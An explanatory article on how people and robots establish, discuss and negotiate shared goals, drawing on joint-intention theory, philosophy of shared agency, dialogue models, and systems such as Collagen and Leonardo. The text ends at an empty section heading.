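# How Humans and Robots Establish Shared Goals: Discussion, Inference and Error

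## What does it mean for a person and a robot to share a goal?

Human-robot collaboration is the study of how people and robots work together towards a common goal. The field draws on robotics, psychology and the philosophy of action, and engineers build robots for such work in factories, hospitals, offices and homes. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on teams of people and artificial agents, defines such teaming as a framework in which humans and agents pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities, and keep coordinating and negotiating. Neither definition specifies what makes a goal shared or how the partners come to have it.

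A person at a kitchen counter has started washing tomatoes for a meal, and a robot is there to help. The robot does not yet know whether she is making soup, pasta or salad, because all three begin with washed tomatoes. These three meals make up the robot's goal list, the set of goals it considers possible (roboticists also call this the hypothesis space). The probabilities it assigns to them are its belief over goals.

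### Goals, plans, intentions and rewards

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent is trying to bring about, such as having tomato soup on the table in this kitchen. A plan is the steps the agent intends to take to reach it. Two agents can have the same goal but different plans. If the person wants to simmer the tomatoes in a pot and the robot turns on the oven because its recipe starts there, the robot has misunderstood her plan but not her goal.

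An intention involves more commitment than a desire. *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action* (Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017), which applies the philosophy of action to robot design, follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in describing intentions as plans of action that an agent chooses and commits to in pursuit of a goal. The person can reasonably want both soup and salad while knowing that she has tomatoes for only one of them, but she cannot sensibly intend to make both. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) adds that an intention puts an agent under pressure to settle on means and filters the options she goes on to consider. Once she intends to make soup, she stops thinking about uses of the tomatoes that would leave none for it. Her intention is therefore a better guide than her desires to what she will do next.

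A reward function is a rule that scores every outcome, so it can express trade-offs that a single goal cannot. The goal "soup on the table" is either met or not, whereas a reward function can weigh a very good soup late in the evening against a passable one now, and can include the state of the kitchen afterwards. A robot given only the goal of soup has no basis for deciding how long to let the pot simmer while the guests wait.

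Partners have to determine which goals they share, and they can do so by discussing the goals directly or by inferring them from statements and actions. Loren Terveen's *Overview of human-computer collaboration* (1995), an early statement of these options, derives this and the field's other basic issues from a definition of collaboration. In the kitchen, the robot can ask which meal the person has in mind. This is a clarifying question, one that serves to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the goal. The robot can also use goal inference, which means working out the goal from what the person does, what she says, or both. In inverse planning, one such method, the robot looks for the goal that would make the observed actions sensible. Speech can be part of a discussion or evidence for inference. If the person says "Get the big pot," she isn't discussing the meal, but the robot can infer that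 it is probably not salad.

### Why the same goal is not yet a shared goal

Suppose the robot correctly guesses that the person's goal is soup and adopts that goal as its own. The two now have the same goal, but most philosophers of action would deny that they share it.

Outward behaviour does not determine whether people are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from John Searle, in which people scattered around a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, so Searle looks for the difference in what the participants intend.

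Compatible aims that everyone knows about are also not enough for a shared goal. Bratman imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside them at the same pace. Each of the three adjusts to avoid bumping into the others and does what suits him best given what they do. Their aims and actions are common ground, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that the others know them too. Even so, the friends are walking together in a way that neither of them is walking with the stranger.

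Suppose a robot adopts a person's goal of making soup but doesn't tell her. It is in roughly the stranger's position, or a worse one, because she doesn't even know its goal. They both salt the pot, and when she goes to answer the door, she has no reason to think anyone is watching the stove.

### The joint persistent goal

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the most exact answer to what else a shared goal requires. It starts from a convoy of two cars, in which A is to lead B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part so long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. The arrangement can still fail. If A realises that he does not know where B lives after all, he has to abandon the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away and leaving B puzzled. The mere possibility of such a discovery is enough to cause problems. If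 B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B has recognised the road, and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over at all.

Their remedy is a state that they call a joint persistent goal. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve *p*, relative to some reason *q*, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants *p* to become true at some point.
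3. They continue to mutually believe that each of them has *p* at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that *p* is true, or that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false.

The notion of a weak goal solves the problem in the convoy example. An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it does not think *p* is true yet and aims at it, or if it has privately concluded that *p* is true or can never be true and aims to make that conclusion a mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues prove that the second kind of aim persists. Once agents share a joint goal, one that privately reaches either conclusion replaces its commitment to *p* with a commitment to letting its partner know.

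In the kitchen example, *p* is that soup is on the table and *q* is that guests are coming. Suppose the robot opens the last crate and finds that the tomatoes have rotted. It can no longer aim at soup, but it may not leave without telling the person. It must also tell her if the soup is ready while she is in another room.

Suppose that the guests cancel and only the person hears of it. The soup can still be made, but there is no longer any point in making it. In the 1990 paper, *q* is an escape clause that releases both partners once they mutually believe it is false, but the definition of a weak goal does not require the person to tell the robot about the cancellation. Cohen and Levesque (1991) returned to the theory in *Teamwork*. Hoffman's (2003) summary, *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, lists irrelevance with success and unachievability among the endings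 that partners need to be able to communicate. The full duty is therefore to tell the partner when the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

Under this definition, neither partner may drop the goal merely because it suspects the other has. If the robot loses sight of the person for a while, it can reasonably keep stirring, because it can count on her to tell it if the work has become futile. The definition also explains why partners say things like "ready" and "uh-huh" as they work, since these signals maintain their mutual belief. Sending them adds overhead. Levesque and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the partners can always reach the right mutual belief eventually, which is optimistic in a noisy kitchen.

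The second condition applies directly to robots that guess a person's goal. A silent guess, however accurate, does not give the robot and the person a mutual belief about that goal. Levesque and colleagues say that suspicion at any level is enough to prevent a joint commitment, so there is none if the person doubts whether the robot has understood her. Goal inference can therefore supply the content of a shared goal, but something else, perhaps only a nod or an obviously well-chosen pot, has to make it shared.

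Failures listed in Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* suggest that the duty to tell matters in practice. They come from demonstrations in 1995 and 1996 in which software pilots flew simulated military helicopters. The pilots had hand-written coordination rules but no general model of teamwork. In one run a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the company at the battle position. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anybody, which led to a needless detour around it. Tambe first added a special rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing as the missions grew. He then built the theory of joint intentions into the agents, as part of a set of about 300 general rules, along with a way of weighing whether a message was worth sending.

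This is good evidence that teams break down when members do not report what they learn. But the team members were all programs, so we can infer little from it about how a person would react to a robot that keeps reporting. Hoffman complained in 2003 that the theory was too far from implementation, and wanted to see it applied to humans and machines working together.

### Meshing plans or mutual obligations?

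Joint persistent goals consist only of beliefs and goals. Philosophers have asked whether sharing a goal requires more, and the two best-known answers, from Bratman and Margaret Gilbert, differ.

Bratman builds shared intention out of individuals' ordinary intentions, interlocked in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, each participant intends that *we* do the thing, not only that I do my part. Each also intends that their detailed plans mesh, so that all of them can be carried out together, and intends to act in accordance with the other's intentions and because of them. Two people who both intend to paint the house, one entirely green and the other entirely purple, do not yet share an intention. They still would not share one if their colours happened to match but neither was disposed to adjust if that changed. In the kitchen, a person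 who wants the soup smooth and a robot that is about to serve it in chunks share an intention only if each is disposed to adjust its plan to fit the other's.

Gilbert starts with what participants owe one another. Suppose Jack and Sue are out for a walk together, and Jack strides ahead so fast that Sue cannot keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert takes this as a sign that Jack had an obligation to her. The obligation comes from a joint commitment, which forms when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other and this is common knowledge between them. Neither of them can rescind it alone. Gilbert treats joint commitment as a basic notion that cannot be reduced to individual intentions.

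Bratman and Gilbert disagree about whether a pillager can hold a plunderer to account for slacking off in the search for loot when they raid a village together. Bratman says he cannot, because there can be no obligation to do one's share of a wicked act. Since the two are still plainly acting together, he concludes that a shared activity does not need mutual obligations, and that any that do occur are ordinary moral ones, which arise from the expectations people create in each other. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does have a special, non-moral obligation, which would exist even if the pillager had coerced him into the raid.

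Her reply is consistent, but it leaves her with an obligation that is hard to explain. Promising and ownership are the obvious models for it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether either could be as independent of morality as she needs it to be. Another of Bratman's examples seems even harder for her to explain. Two fans of Ayn Rand tell each other "no obligations" before singing a duet, yet they still seem to be singing together.

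The difference matters in the kitchen if the person decides, halfway through the chopping, that she would rather have salad. On Gilbert's account, she needs the robot's agreement to end the commitment to soup, and few people would buy a robot on those terms. Many philosophers find this requirement too strong even between humans, and would accept a commitment that either party can leave alone. A joint commitment in this weaker sense, which suits robotics, is an undertaking by two or more agents to pursue a goal together, which none may drop without telling the others. This is close to what Levesque and colleagues define, and it keeps the part of Gilbert's idea that stops people from leaving without saying so.

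### Can a robot commit itself, or only act as if it did?

Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, call one natural objection to all of this "But robots can't commit!" Being committed means resisting tempting alternatives, but a robot that always takes the option it is programmed to value most cannot resist that option. One could program it to value its commitments most, but then it seems to keep its word because of the programming, not the commitment. In the strict philosophical sense, moreover, a commitment is an obligation that one agent has to another after giving an assurance that the other has acknowledged. Anyone who doubts that a robot can have obligations will say that it can at best imitate a partner.

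The opposite answer is that the conditions concern how an agent's states work, and that a robot's states can work in the right way. Levesque and colleagues wrote their definition for both people and machines, and they explain in a footnote that "his" should be read as "its" for robots. Bratman also explains intention by its role in planning and the norms that go with that role. Clodic and colleagues point out that a common type of robot control system has three layers, for deciding, executing and moving, which resemble the three levels of intention in Pacherie's theory of human action. Engineers could therefore try to build much of what the theories require, though this doesn't prove that robots have intentions.

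An example from Clodic and colleagues shows how one might check whether a robot shares a goal with a person. The two are stacking blocks, and the person drops a block on the robot's side of the table. A robot that adapts only to its partner's actions will push the block back within the person's reach, while one that adapts to the joint goal will place the block on the stack itself. The second robot behaves as an agent with a shared goal would, whatever one thinks about its inner life. In philosophy, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) make a related move in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*. They observe that four decades of work have explained acting jointly by the agents' inner states, and propose a notion of a collective goal that is neutral about such mechanisms.

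Michael and Salice leave the question open and separate commitment in the strict sense from the *sense* of commitment, which people can have when no commitment exists. For example, a man tidying the living room picks up a ball, his dog runs over, and he feels that he has to play fetch. Two colleagues who have smoked together on the balcony at every coffee break for years, without ever agreeing to, feel that an explanation is due when one of them stays away. On this view, a person has a sense that her partner is committed to the extent that she expects the partner's contribution because her own goal depends on it. The partner has a sense of being committed to the extent that this expectation motivates it to contribute. The engineer's challenge is then to build robots that people treat as committed and that register what people expect of them.

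This is a sensible way to proceed, but it is a proposal, not a finding, and it carries a risk. Michael and Salice note that one partner can rely on a commitment which the other does not feel. A robot with a reassuring manner and no mechanism for reporting failure would create that situation. Coordination depends on whether the robot keeps to the goal and tells the person when the soup has gone wrong, and it can do both without anybody deciding whether it is "really" committed. But if the person wants to reproach the robot, or believes that she owes it something, then whether it is really committed matters again, and the pragmatic approach cannot answer that question.

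### Whose goal is it?

The phrase "shared goal" covers two arrangements. In the first, the person chooses the goal and the robot adopts it. If she decides to make soup, then as far as the goal is concerned, the robot only has to find out what she decided. In the second, both help choose the goal. The robot might report that there are too few tomatoes for soup and propose salad, and their discussion would determine the meal.

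Much of the theory fits only one of these arrangements. Assistance games fit the first. In these models, the person and the robot have the same reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Bratman's account fits the second, because he limits it to small-scale cases without asymmetric authority, such as two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. A kitchen robot that takes its goals from the cook is more like the orchestra player, so his conditions do not automatically apply to it. According to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, the main difference between acting alone and collaborating is how decisions are made. A lone agent controls all of its own reasoning and updating, while in collaboration the responsibility for decisions is distributed among the partners, who have to coordinate their changes of mind.

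The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that a puzzle about intention also arises when both sides have a say. To intend something is to settle it. If what we cook is partly up to you, I cannot settle that we cook soup, so it seems I cannot intend it. Velleman's solution is that each of us intends it on condition that the other does too. Critics object that two such conditional intentions may settle nothing, since both of us could just as reasonably do nothing. Bratman answers that I can intend what we do as long as I can reasonably predict that you will go along, much as I can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if the forecast is good. The puzzle hardly arises when the robot adopts the person's goal, because the person settles the matter and can rely on the robot to follow.

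A robot can be useful without adopting its user's goal. Michael and Salice mention a patient who takes her pills regularly because she has made a commitment to her robot nurse. The goal may have come from a doctor, and the patient may have little enthusiasm for it.

### What the partners can be unsure about

John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie, as Clodic and colleagues report, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can undermine joint action. Motivational uncertainty is about whether the partners' interests converge on a goal they could pursue together, and whether their preferences will stay the same. A robot faces it when it does not know whether the meal is soup or salad, or when it knows the meal is soup but has seen the person change her mind before. Instrumental uncertainty is about the plan. The partners have agreed on soup, but they may not know which recipe to follow, who chops,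 or when the robot should reach across the counter. Common-ground uncertainty is about how much of this the partners know they share. The robot and the person may each be sure that the meal is soup but unsure whether the other is.

If the robot asks what the meal is and the person answers, the robot learns the goal and both know that it has learnt it. Watching the person mainly helps the robot work out the meal, and doesn't show the person what the robot has learnt. The robot therefore has a reason to speak even when it could have guessed.

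All three kinds arise between two humans, but Clodic and colleagues argue that they apply less strongly when one partner is a robot. Two people can assume a great deal about what the other knows because both are human, but a person and a robot cannot assume as much about each other. People find it hard to form correct intuitions about what a robot can see or do, and may assume it understands the scene when it does not. The robot needs a model of what the person knows and perceives, kept separate from its record of what it perceives itself.

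Much of the research on teamwork begins after the partners have chosen the goal. The block-stacking scenario assumes that the task has been set, for example by a dedicated command from the human, and Clodic and colleagues say that how this happens is beyond the scope of their paper. *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (1999) divides cooperation into four stages: an agent recognises the potential for it, solicits assistance, agrees a joint plan with the others, and carries the plan out with them. Choosing the goal is not one of the stages. Nate Blaylock, whose collaborative problem-solving model of dialogue includes the choice of goals, finds the same omission in SharedPlans, a prominent theory of how groups build plans. Levesque and colleagues write that the real problem between people is arriving at a truly shared commitment, and they acknowledge that their definition describes that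 state without providing a way to reach it or to recognise it in others.

In lecture slides on joint persistent goals, Peter Stone lists communication and observation as ways to establish a shared goal, then asks the class whether there are any others. Observation requires the partners to be present together.

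## How can they settle a goal by talking?

Partners settle a goal in conversation when one proposes it and the other accepts. To take part, a robot has to work out whether an utterance was a proposal, what it proposed, and whether the reply accepted it. The theory of joint persistent goals leaves out these steps. In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Rochester tried to describe them in the collaborative problem-solving model, which treats each utterance in a task as an attempt to change what the partners are jointly doing or committed to.

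### Acts on a goal

Blaylock (2002), in *Managing Communicative Intentions in Dialogue Using a Collaborative Problem-Solving Model*, set out a preliminary version, and Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson, in *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*, developed it. They call goals "objectives" and plans "recipes". The model begins with one agent working alone, which can change its commitment to a goal in five ways:

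- **Adopt:** the agent commits itself to the goal. The robot adopts the goal of having soup on the table.
- **Select:** the agent moves an adopted goal into the small set that guides what it is doing now.
- **Defer:** the agent takes a goal out of that set but stays committed to it, as when the robot leaves the soup to answer the door.
- **Abandon:** the agent drops its commitment before it has achieved the goal.
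- **Release:** the agent drops its commitment because it believes it has achieved the goal.

A robot can commit to washing up after the meal without starting on it now, because adopting a goal and selecting it are separate acts. The robot does not automatically release the goal of making soup when the soup is ready, since it may not have noticed. Further acts cover the reasoning before a commitment, in which the agent identifies, evaluates and modifies possible goals. Blaylock and colleagues do not claim that either list is complete.

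Each act also has a joint version, which no agent can perform alone. A joint commitment requires each partner to have the right beliefs and commitments, and neither partner can directly change the other's. If the robot decides on soup, it changes only its own beliefs and commitments. To change the person's, it has to communicate with her, and she has to cooperate.

### "Let's go to the park"

In the model, a single agent can perform four interaction acts. It can *initiate* a proposal, *continue* it by adding something new, *complete* it by accepting it as it stands, or *reject* it. Blaylock illustrates these acts with a user and a system choosing an outing. The user says "Let's go to the park", which initiates the joint adoption of a goal. If the system answers "OK", it completes the proposal and they have adopted the goal together. If it answers "No", the proposal fails and their joint state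 stays the same, so they don't share the goal even if the user still wants to go to the park.

A speaker can also begin a proposal without naming a goal, as in "What should we do?" The reply "Let's go to the park" continues the proposal by naming one, and "OK" completes it. In Blaylock's longest version, the partners move from "somewhere" to a park, then to a big park, then to Ellison Park, and the "OK" comes only on the sixth turn. Both partners help to choose the goal, but they have no joint goal until that last turn, even if every earlier reply sounds agreeable. A robot that set off for the nearest park after the third turn would be acting too early.

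A reply can therefore be cooperative without accepting the proposal. In another example, a medication adviser tells a user to take his Zoloft, and he asks where it is. His question continues the proposal because it neither accepts nor refuses it. He completes the proposal only when he says "OK" and takes the pill. Refusals can be cooperative too. When a user planning an emergency response suggests the first ambulance, the system rejects it as too far away and proposes a closer one, which the user accepts. That exchange concerns the plan, but disagreement over the goal itself raises questions of authority that these four moves do not resolve.

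Abandoning a goal together is a joint act like any other, so under the model, as under Gilbert's account, a robot could refuse when the person proposes giving up on the soup. A designer can prevent this by making the robot accept every such proposal. The designer has to add that rule to the model, which allows any arrangement from one partner giving all the orders to both having an equal say.

The support for the model consists of worked dialogues and early use in TRIPS, Rochester's dialogue system. Blaylock called the interaction acts perhaps the "least well formulated" part of the model. In TRIPS, developers still had to write separate software for each subject area to recognise which act a user was performing.

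### When is a remark a proposal?

*Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2006) describes a software assistant that helps with office tasks. A user tells it that she wants to purchase a projector for her class, and the right response depends on recognizing what she means. She may be reporting a desire, in which case the assistant can say "OK" and note it. She may be describing a goal she is pursuing by herself, in which case it can say "Good luck with that." Or she may be proposing that they buy the projector together, which is the only reading that leads to a joint goal.

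The assistant chooses that reading whenever it can, because its job is to assist. Before adopting the goal, it checks whether it knows a type of task that matches the request. Favoring that reading is reasonable for an office program that can confirm an order before placing it, but less so for a kitchen robot. A person who says "I'd love some soup" may only be making conversation, and the robot could cut up the tomatoes before she corrects it. Using wording and context to choose between such readings is a problem of goal inference.

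### Hearing, understanding and accepting

Even a clear proposal can be misunderstood. Psychologists use the term *grounding* for the process by which partners make sure they have understood each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare conversation to a piano duet. The two pianists must coordinate on content, by playing the same piece, and on process, by matching their entrances, tempo and loudness. People in a conversation must also coordinate on both, and Clark and Brennan write that to coordinate on process, they must update their common ground "moment by moment".

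What one partner says enters the common ground only when both partners have sufficient evidence that the listener has understood and accepted it. Suppose the person says "Let's make soup" while the extractor fan is running. The robot may not hear her, may hear her but not know which soup she means, or may understand her but be unable to help because it cannot lift the pot. She needs to be able to tell these cases apart to know what to do next.

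If the robot says only "OK", she can't tell whether it heard the words, understood them, or accepted the goal. In Ferguson and Allen's office, "OK" may mean just that the assistant has noted a wish. A more specific reply is better evidence. If the robot says "Tomato soup, in the big pot", she learns what it understood and can correct it, but she may still have to wait until it fetches the pot to be sure it has agreed.

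How much evidence of understanding the partners should seek depends on what they are doing. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of Don and Michael arranging to meet at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it matters little whether Michael is on time, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the arrangement. By the same reasoning, a robot needs more confirmation before it cuts up the last tomatoes than before it fetches a pot.

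### Collagen: a record of shared goals

One of the most explicit early attempts to keep track of joint goals used a software agent rather than a robot. *COLLAGEN* (Rich and Sidner, 1998) describes a program that manages the collaboration between a user and such an agent, tested on planning air travel. Collagen divides the session into segments, each with its own purpose, and keeps the open segments in a stack. When the partners take up a new sub-goal, Collagen puts it on top of the stack, and when they achieve it, Collagen removes it and returns to the goal underneath. A tree shows how each sub-goal serves the larger one and, where the partners have decided, who will do what.

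Collagen checks each new utterance or mouse click against the goal on top of the stack. The act may achieve that goal, carry out a step towards it, choose a plan for it, settle who will act, or fill in a missing detail. If it does none of these, Collagen treats it as an interruption and opens a new segment.

In the sample session, a sales representative has to visit Dallas, Denver and San Francisco and be home in Boston by Friday evening. She proposes scheduling a trip, and the agent says "Ok". After she marks the route, it asks how she wants to schedule the trip, and she chooses to work backwards from the final leg. Later she restricts the search to American Airlines, which leaves no possible itineraries. The agent searches the flight database, proposes adding United and makes the change once she agrees, which gives her four itineraries. At any point she can open a history that groups everything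 they have done by its purpose. She can also tell the agent that she has stopped pursuing a goal. Rich and Sidner recommend this when the agent has misunderstood the goal.

Collagen could do little to settle the overall goal, however. The test application had only one, scheduling a trip. The user could only choose her utterances from menus that Collagen generated from the state of the task. Sidner had designed an artificial language for negotiation, but Collagen implemented only its acts of proposing and accepting, and it had no general support for grounding. The travel agent took an unprompted "ok" to mean that the user was handing over control, which is yet another meaning of the word. Rich and Sidner had watched seven people use the travel application without the agent, but had not yet studied whether the agent helped.

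### Leonardo: a robot that signals what it has understood

In 2004 Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal applied joint intention theory to a robot, as Hoffman had called for a year earlier. Their paper *Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* describes Leonardo, an expressive humanoid that works with a person on a row of three buttons. The person names a task, such as switching all the buttons on and then off. Leonardo looks at the buttons to show that it has understood, or shrugs if it doesn't know the task.

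Leonardo cannot speak, but it uses different gestures for cases that "OK" does not distinguish. It leans forward and raises an ear when it cannot make out the words, and cocks its head and shrugs when it does not understand the request. It shakes its head when it understands but cannot comply. A short nod confirms that it has taken something in, while a longer one means "yes". Its gaze also helps with grounding. When the person points at a button, Leonardo looks at the one it thinks she means, so she can catch a mistake before Leonardo acts on it.

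The robot also puts the duty to tell into practice by reporting on the state of the task. It tracks whether each goal has been met, whoever meets it. If the person presses the last button while Leonardo is busy with another, it glances at the change, nods and drops that step from its own list. If she moves a button out of its reach, it looks at the button, then at her, and holds out its arms to ask for help.

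Leonardo, though, negotiates only whose turn it is. The person picks the task, and the robot cannot suggest a different one. It offers to take a step by pointing to itself, and if she does not respond within a certain time, it counts her silence as agreement. This rule is reasonable for pressing a button, because she can easily step in, but silence would be poor evidence that she had agreed to a whole meal. Hoffman and Breazeal were still running studies with untrained users. In preliminary results, people felt significantly better able to read the robot's internal state, and efficiency improved somewhat.

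### What language models changed

Collagen's users chose from menus, and Leonardo understood only a small grammar written for its task. Large language models have removed much of that restriction, so a person can now begin with "something warm, there are six of us" and expect a relevant reply. *Talk to Act* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic conversations for testing robots, argues that it is often unrealistic to expect people at home to learn a rigid way of addressing a machine, and that robots should cope with messy speech.

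Some recent systems use this ability to settle matters before the robot acts. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes AdaptBot, which combines a language model with a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts. AdaptBot breaks a generic command into specific actions and talks to the person to resolve ambiguities. The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes GenComUI, which displays a language model's plan so that the user can check it before the robot begins. In the Rochester model's terms, AdaptBot continues a proposal that the person has initiated, while GenComUI gives the user a plan to complete or reject. Both settle the details of a request or how to carry it out, but the person and robot don't choose a goal together. The same review covers LILAC, which takes spoken corrections while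 the robot is moving, so it repairs an understanding instead of establishing one beforehand.

Language models are worse at grounding than their fluency suggests. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that these models produce fewer grounding acts than people do and tend to presume common ground instead of building it. The acts they do produce are weak evidence of a shared goal. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a model can perform them through habits of language, such as repeating its partner's words, without any shared plan or goal. When a person repeats "tomato soup" back to the cook, she can usually assume he has understood. She has less reason to assume this when a language model repeats the words, and may do better to check which pot the robot picks up.

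Several designs therefore separate the language model from the component that decides what to do. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), the model turns conversation into evidence for an explicit planner, which allocates the work. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) puts a cognitive agent with its own memory in control of the robot, and the agent uses a language model to interpret what the person says. Older systems were divided in a similar way, and the separation gives engineers a distinct component to inspect when the robot does the wrong thing.

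An explicit plan or memory may contain only what the robot concluded, not what both partners accepted. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) address this gap by comparing ways to represent common ground so that a model can refer back to it later in a conversation. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* examines what happens when a personal software agent compresses an exchange into its memory and acts on it in a later session. Suppose the person and the robot agree on Tuesday to leave salt out of the soup because one guest cannot have it. If the robot's memory on Friday records only that the person likes unsalted food, the robot has lost both the agreement and the reason for it, which it would need to judge when the agreement no longer applies.

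Testing is at an early stage. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* reports a simple proof-of-concept experiment with ChatGPT for each of three problems in understanding language. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) proposes a similar combination of a cognitive agent and a language model, but work on its prototype, in a simulated environment, had only just begun. *Talk to Act* calls it an open question whether language models can reliably handle natural conversation with robots over many turns. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), a four-legged robot and a humanoid coordinate by sending messages, but language models control both and no person takes part. These tests address whether a model can interpret instructions or work with another model, but they show little about whether a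 person and a robot come away from a conversation with the same goal.

### What discussion costs

Discussion takes time that the partners could spend on the task. In one condition of the experiment with the four-legged robot and the humanoid, sending or reading a message uses up a planning step that the agent could have spent on moving or picking something up. Whether discussion is worth the time depends on how likely it is that the partners don't already share the information, how much effort sharing it would take, and what would go wrong if they didn't share it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* reports all three as influences on grounding. A robot has to weigh the same things when deciding when to ask a question.

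Discussion also takes attention, which the person may need for a hot pan. Rich and Sidner found it awkward to seize the user's cursor when their agent had something to contribute, so they had the agent wave its own hand-shaped cursor and let the user ignore it. Some observers told them the agent should just interrupt. A user absorbed in her work can miss a wave, but an interruption may set her back more than the agent's suggestion helps. A robot in the kitchen faces the same choice whenever it notices a problem while the cook is busy.

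Some goals are hard to discuss because the person cannot put them into words. The traveller in Rich and Sidner's example could say that she had to be home by five on Friday. She also wanted to fly with American Airlines because she was close to earning a free trip, but the application gave her no way to specify how much inconvenience she would accept for the extra miles. Rich and Sidner doubted that a person could state this in advance, and they regarded such gaps as typical of design and many other tasks. The traveller cannot state her reward function, but she can compare two itineraries once she sees them. Similarly, the cook can say at the start that she wants soup, but she only knows whether it is thick enough when she tastes it. If a robot asks her beforehand how thick it should be, she may answer confidently and then change her mind on tasting it.

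## What happens when they want different things?

A person and a robot can disagree about the facts, the means or the goal. Suppose the person says "Let's make soup" and the robot answers that salad would be better. If she thinks there are twelve tomatoes and the robot has counted three, they disagree about a fact and can settle it by looking in the crate. If they agree on soup but not on the recipe, they disagree about the means. They disagree about the goal only if they would still aim for different meals after agreeing on all the facts.

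A robot "wants" whatever goal a person or company gave it. The user's husband may have asked it to save most of the tomatoes for tomorrow, or a doctor may have told it to keep her off salty food. A dispute with a robot over the goal may therefore be a dispute between two people, one of whom is absent.

The kind of disagreement also depends on how the partners describe the goal. If both are trying to feed six guests, soup and salad are two ways to do that, and they can compare how long each takes and how many people it feeds. If the person has been looking forward to soup all day, that comparison won't settle the disagreement, because soup is part of what the person wants.

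### Propose, evaluate, modify

Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Sandra Carberry (1994) worked out how a program could handle disagreement in conversation. *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* describes their cycle, called Propose-Evaluate-Modify. One partner proposes an action or a belief, and the other evaluates it and either accepts it or proposes a change. The first partner then evaluates the change in the same way, so the cycle can repeat inside itself for as long as they disagree.

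Chu-Carroll and Carberry's later paper, *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation*, follows the cycle through a short exchange between a program and a user. We can picture the program as advising a student on her courses. It says it thinks Dr. Smith is teaching AI next semester, and the student replies that he isn't, because he is going on sabbatical next year.

The program represents her reply as a tree, with the claim about teaching at the top and the claim about the sabbatical underneath as support. It evaluates the support first, since that may affect whether it accepts the claim above. It rates its own beliefs as warranted, strong or weak, based on factors such as the expertise of the source. Each piece of evidence consists of a belief and a link from that belief to a conclusion, and is only as strong as the weaker of the two. The program has a warranted belief that Dr. Smith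 has postponed his sabbatical until 1997, and a warranted link from that belief to the conclusion that he won't be on sabbatical next year. It also has a strong belief that he will not be visiting IBM, which may be the only place he wants to spend a sabbatical. It therefore rejects the student's claim about the sabbatical. It accepts her point that professors on sabbatical do not teach, but because it rejects the claim that Dr. Smith will be on sabbatical, it has no reason to change its belief about the course.

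If the evidence for and against the claim had been nearly equal, the program would have started an exchange of information with the student before deciding whether to reject the claim. Both could then have reconsidered. The student's information might have led the program to accept the claim, leaving nothing to negotiate.

A conflict is worth raising only if it affects the top of the tree. If the program had agreed that Dr. Smith was not teaching AI, but its information was that he was retiring, it would not have disputed the claim about his sabbatical, because the student's plan would be the same either way. When a conflict does affect the plan, the program has to raise it as soon as it detects it.

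The program must then choose what to dispute. It could argue that Dr. Smith is teaching, that he is not on sabbatical, or both. It addresses the belief most likely to resolve the main conflict and leaves alone any claim it does not expect to refute. If refuting the student's supporting claim would be enough, the program does that, because a conversation is easier to follow when it stays on the point just raised. The first candidate here is therefore the claim that Dr. Smith is on sabbatical, and the best evidence against it is that the sabbatical was postponed.

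The program may change the proposal only once it and the student both believe that her claim is unacceptable, so it has to give her its evidence and let her evaluate it. She may know that the postponement fell through. If so, she proposes a correction of her own, which the program should accept if her evidence is better.

People seem to do something similar. *Collaborative Response Generation in Planning Dialogues* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1998) reports an analysis of 3,377 turns of conversation about booking flights, choosing films and a planning task called TRAINS. Speakers rejected 133 proposals, discarding five outright and modifying the other 128. In one case, a travel agent told a customer that the 4:30 Delta flight had sold out and offered the 4:10 through Dallas instead.

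That figure is less encouraging about conflicting goals than it looks, because Chu-Carroll and Carberry count a proposal as modified if the conversation keeps pursuing the sub-goal that the rejected proposal was meant to serve. The customer still wanted to fly to the same place at about the same time. In the 128 cases, people kept the goal and changed the means, as one would expect of partners who agreed about the goal from the start.

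### Why better arguments may not settle a goal

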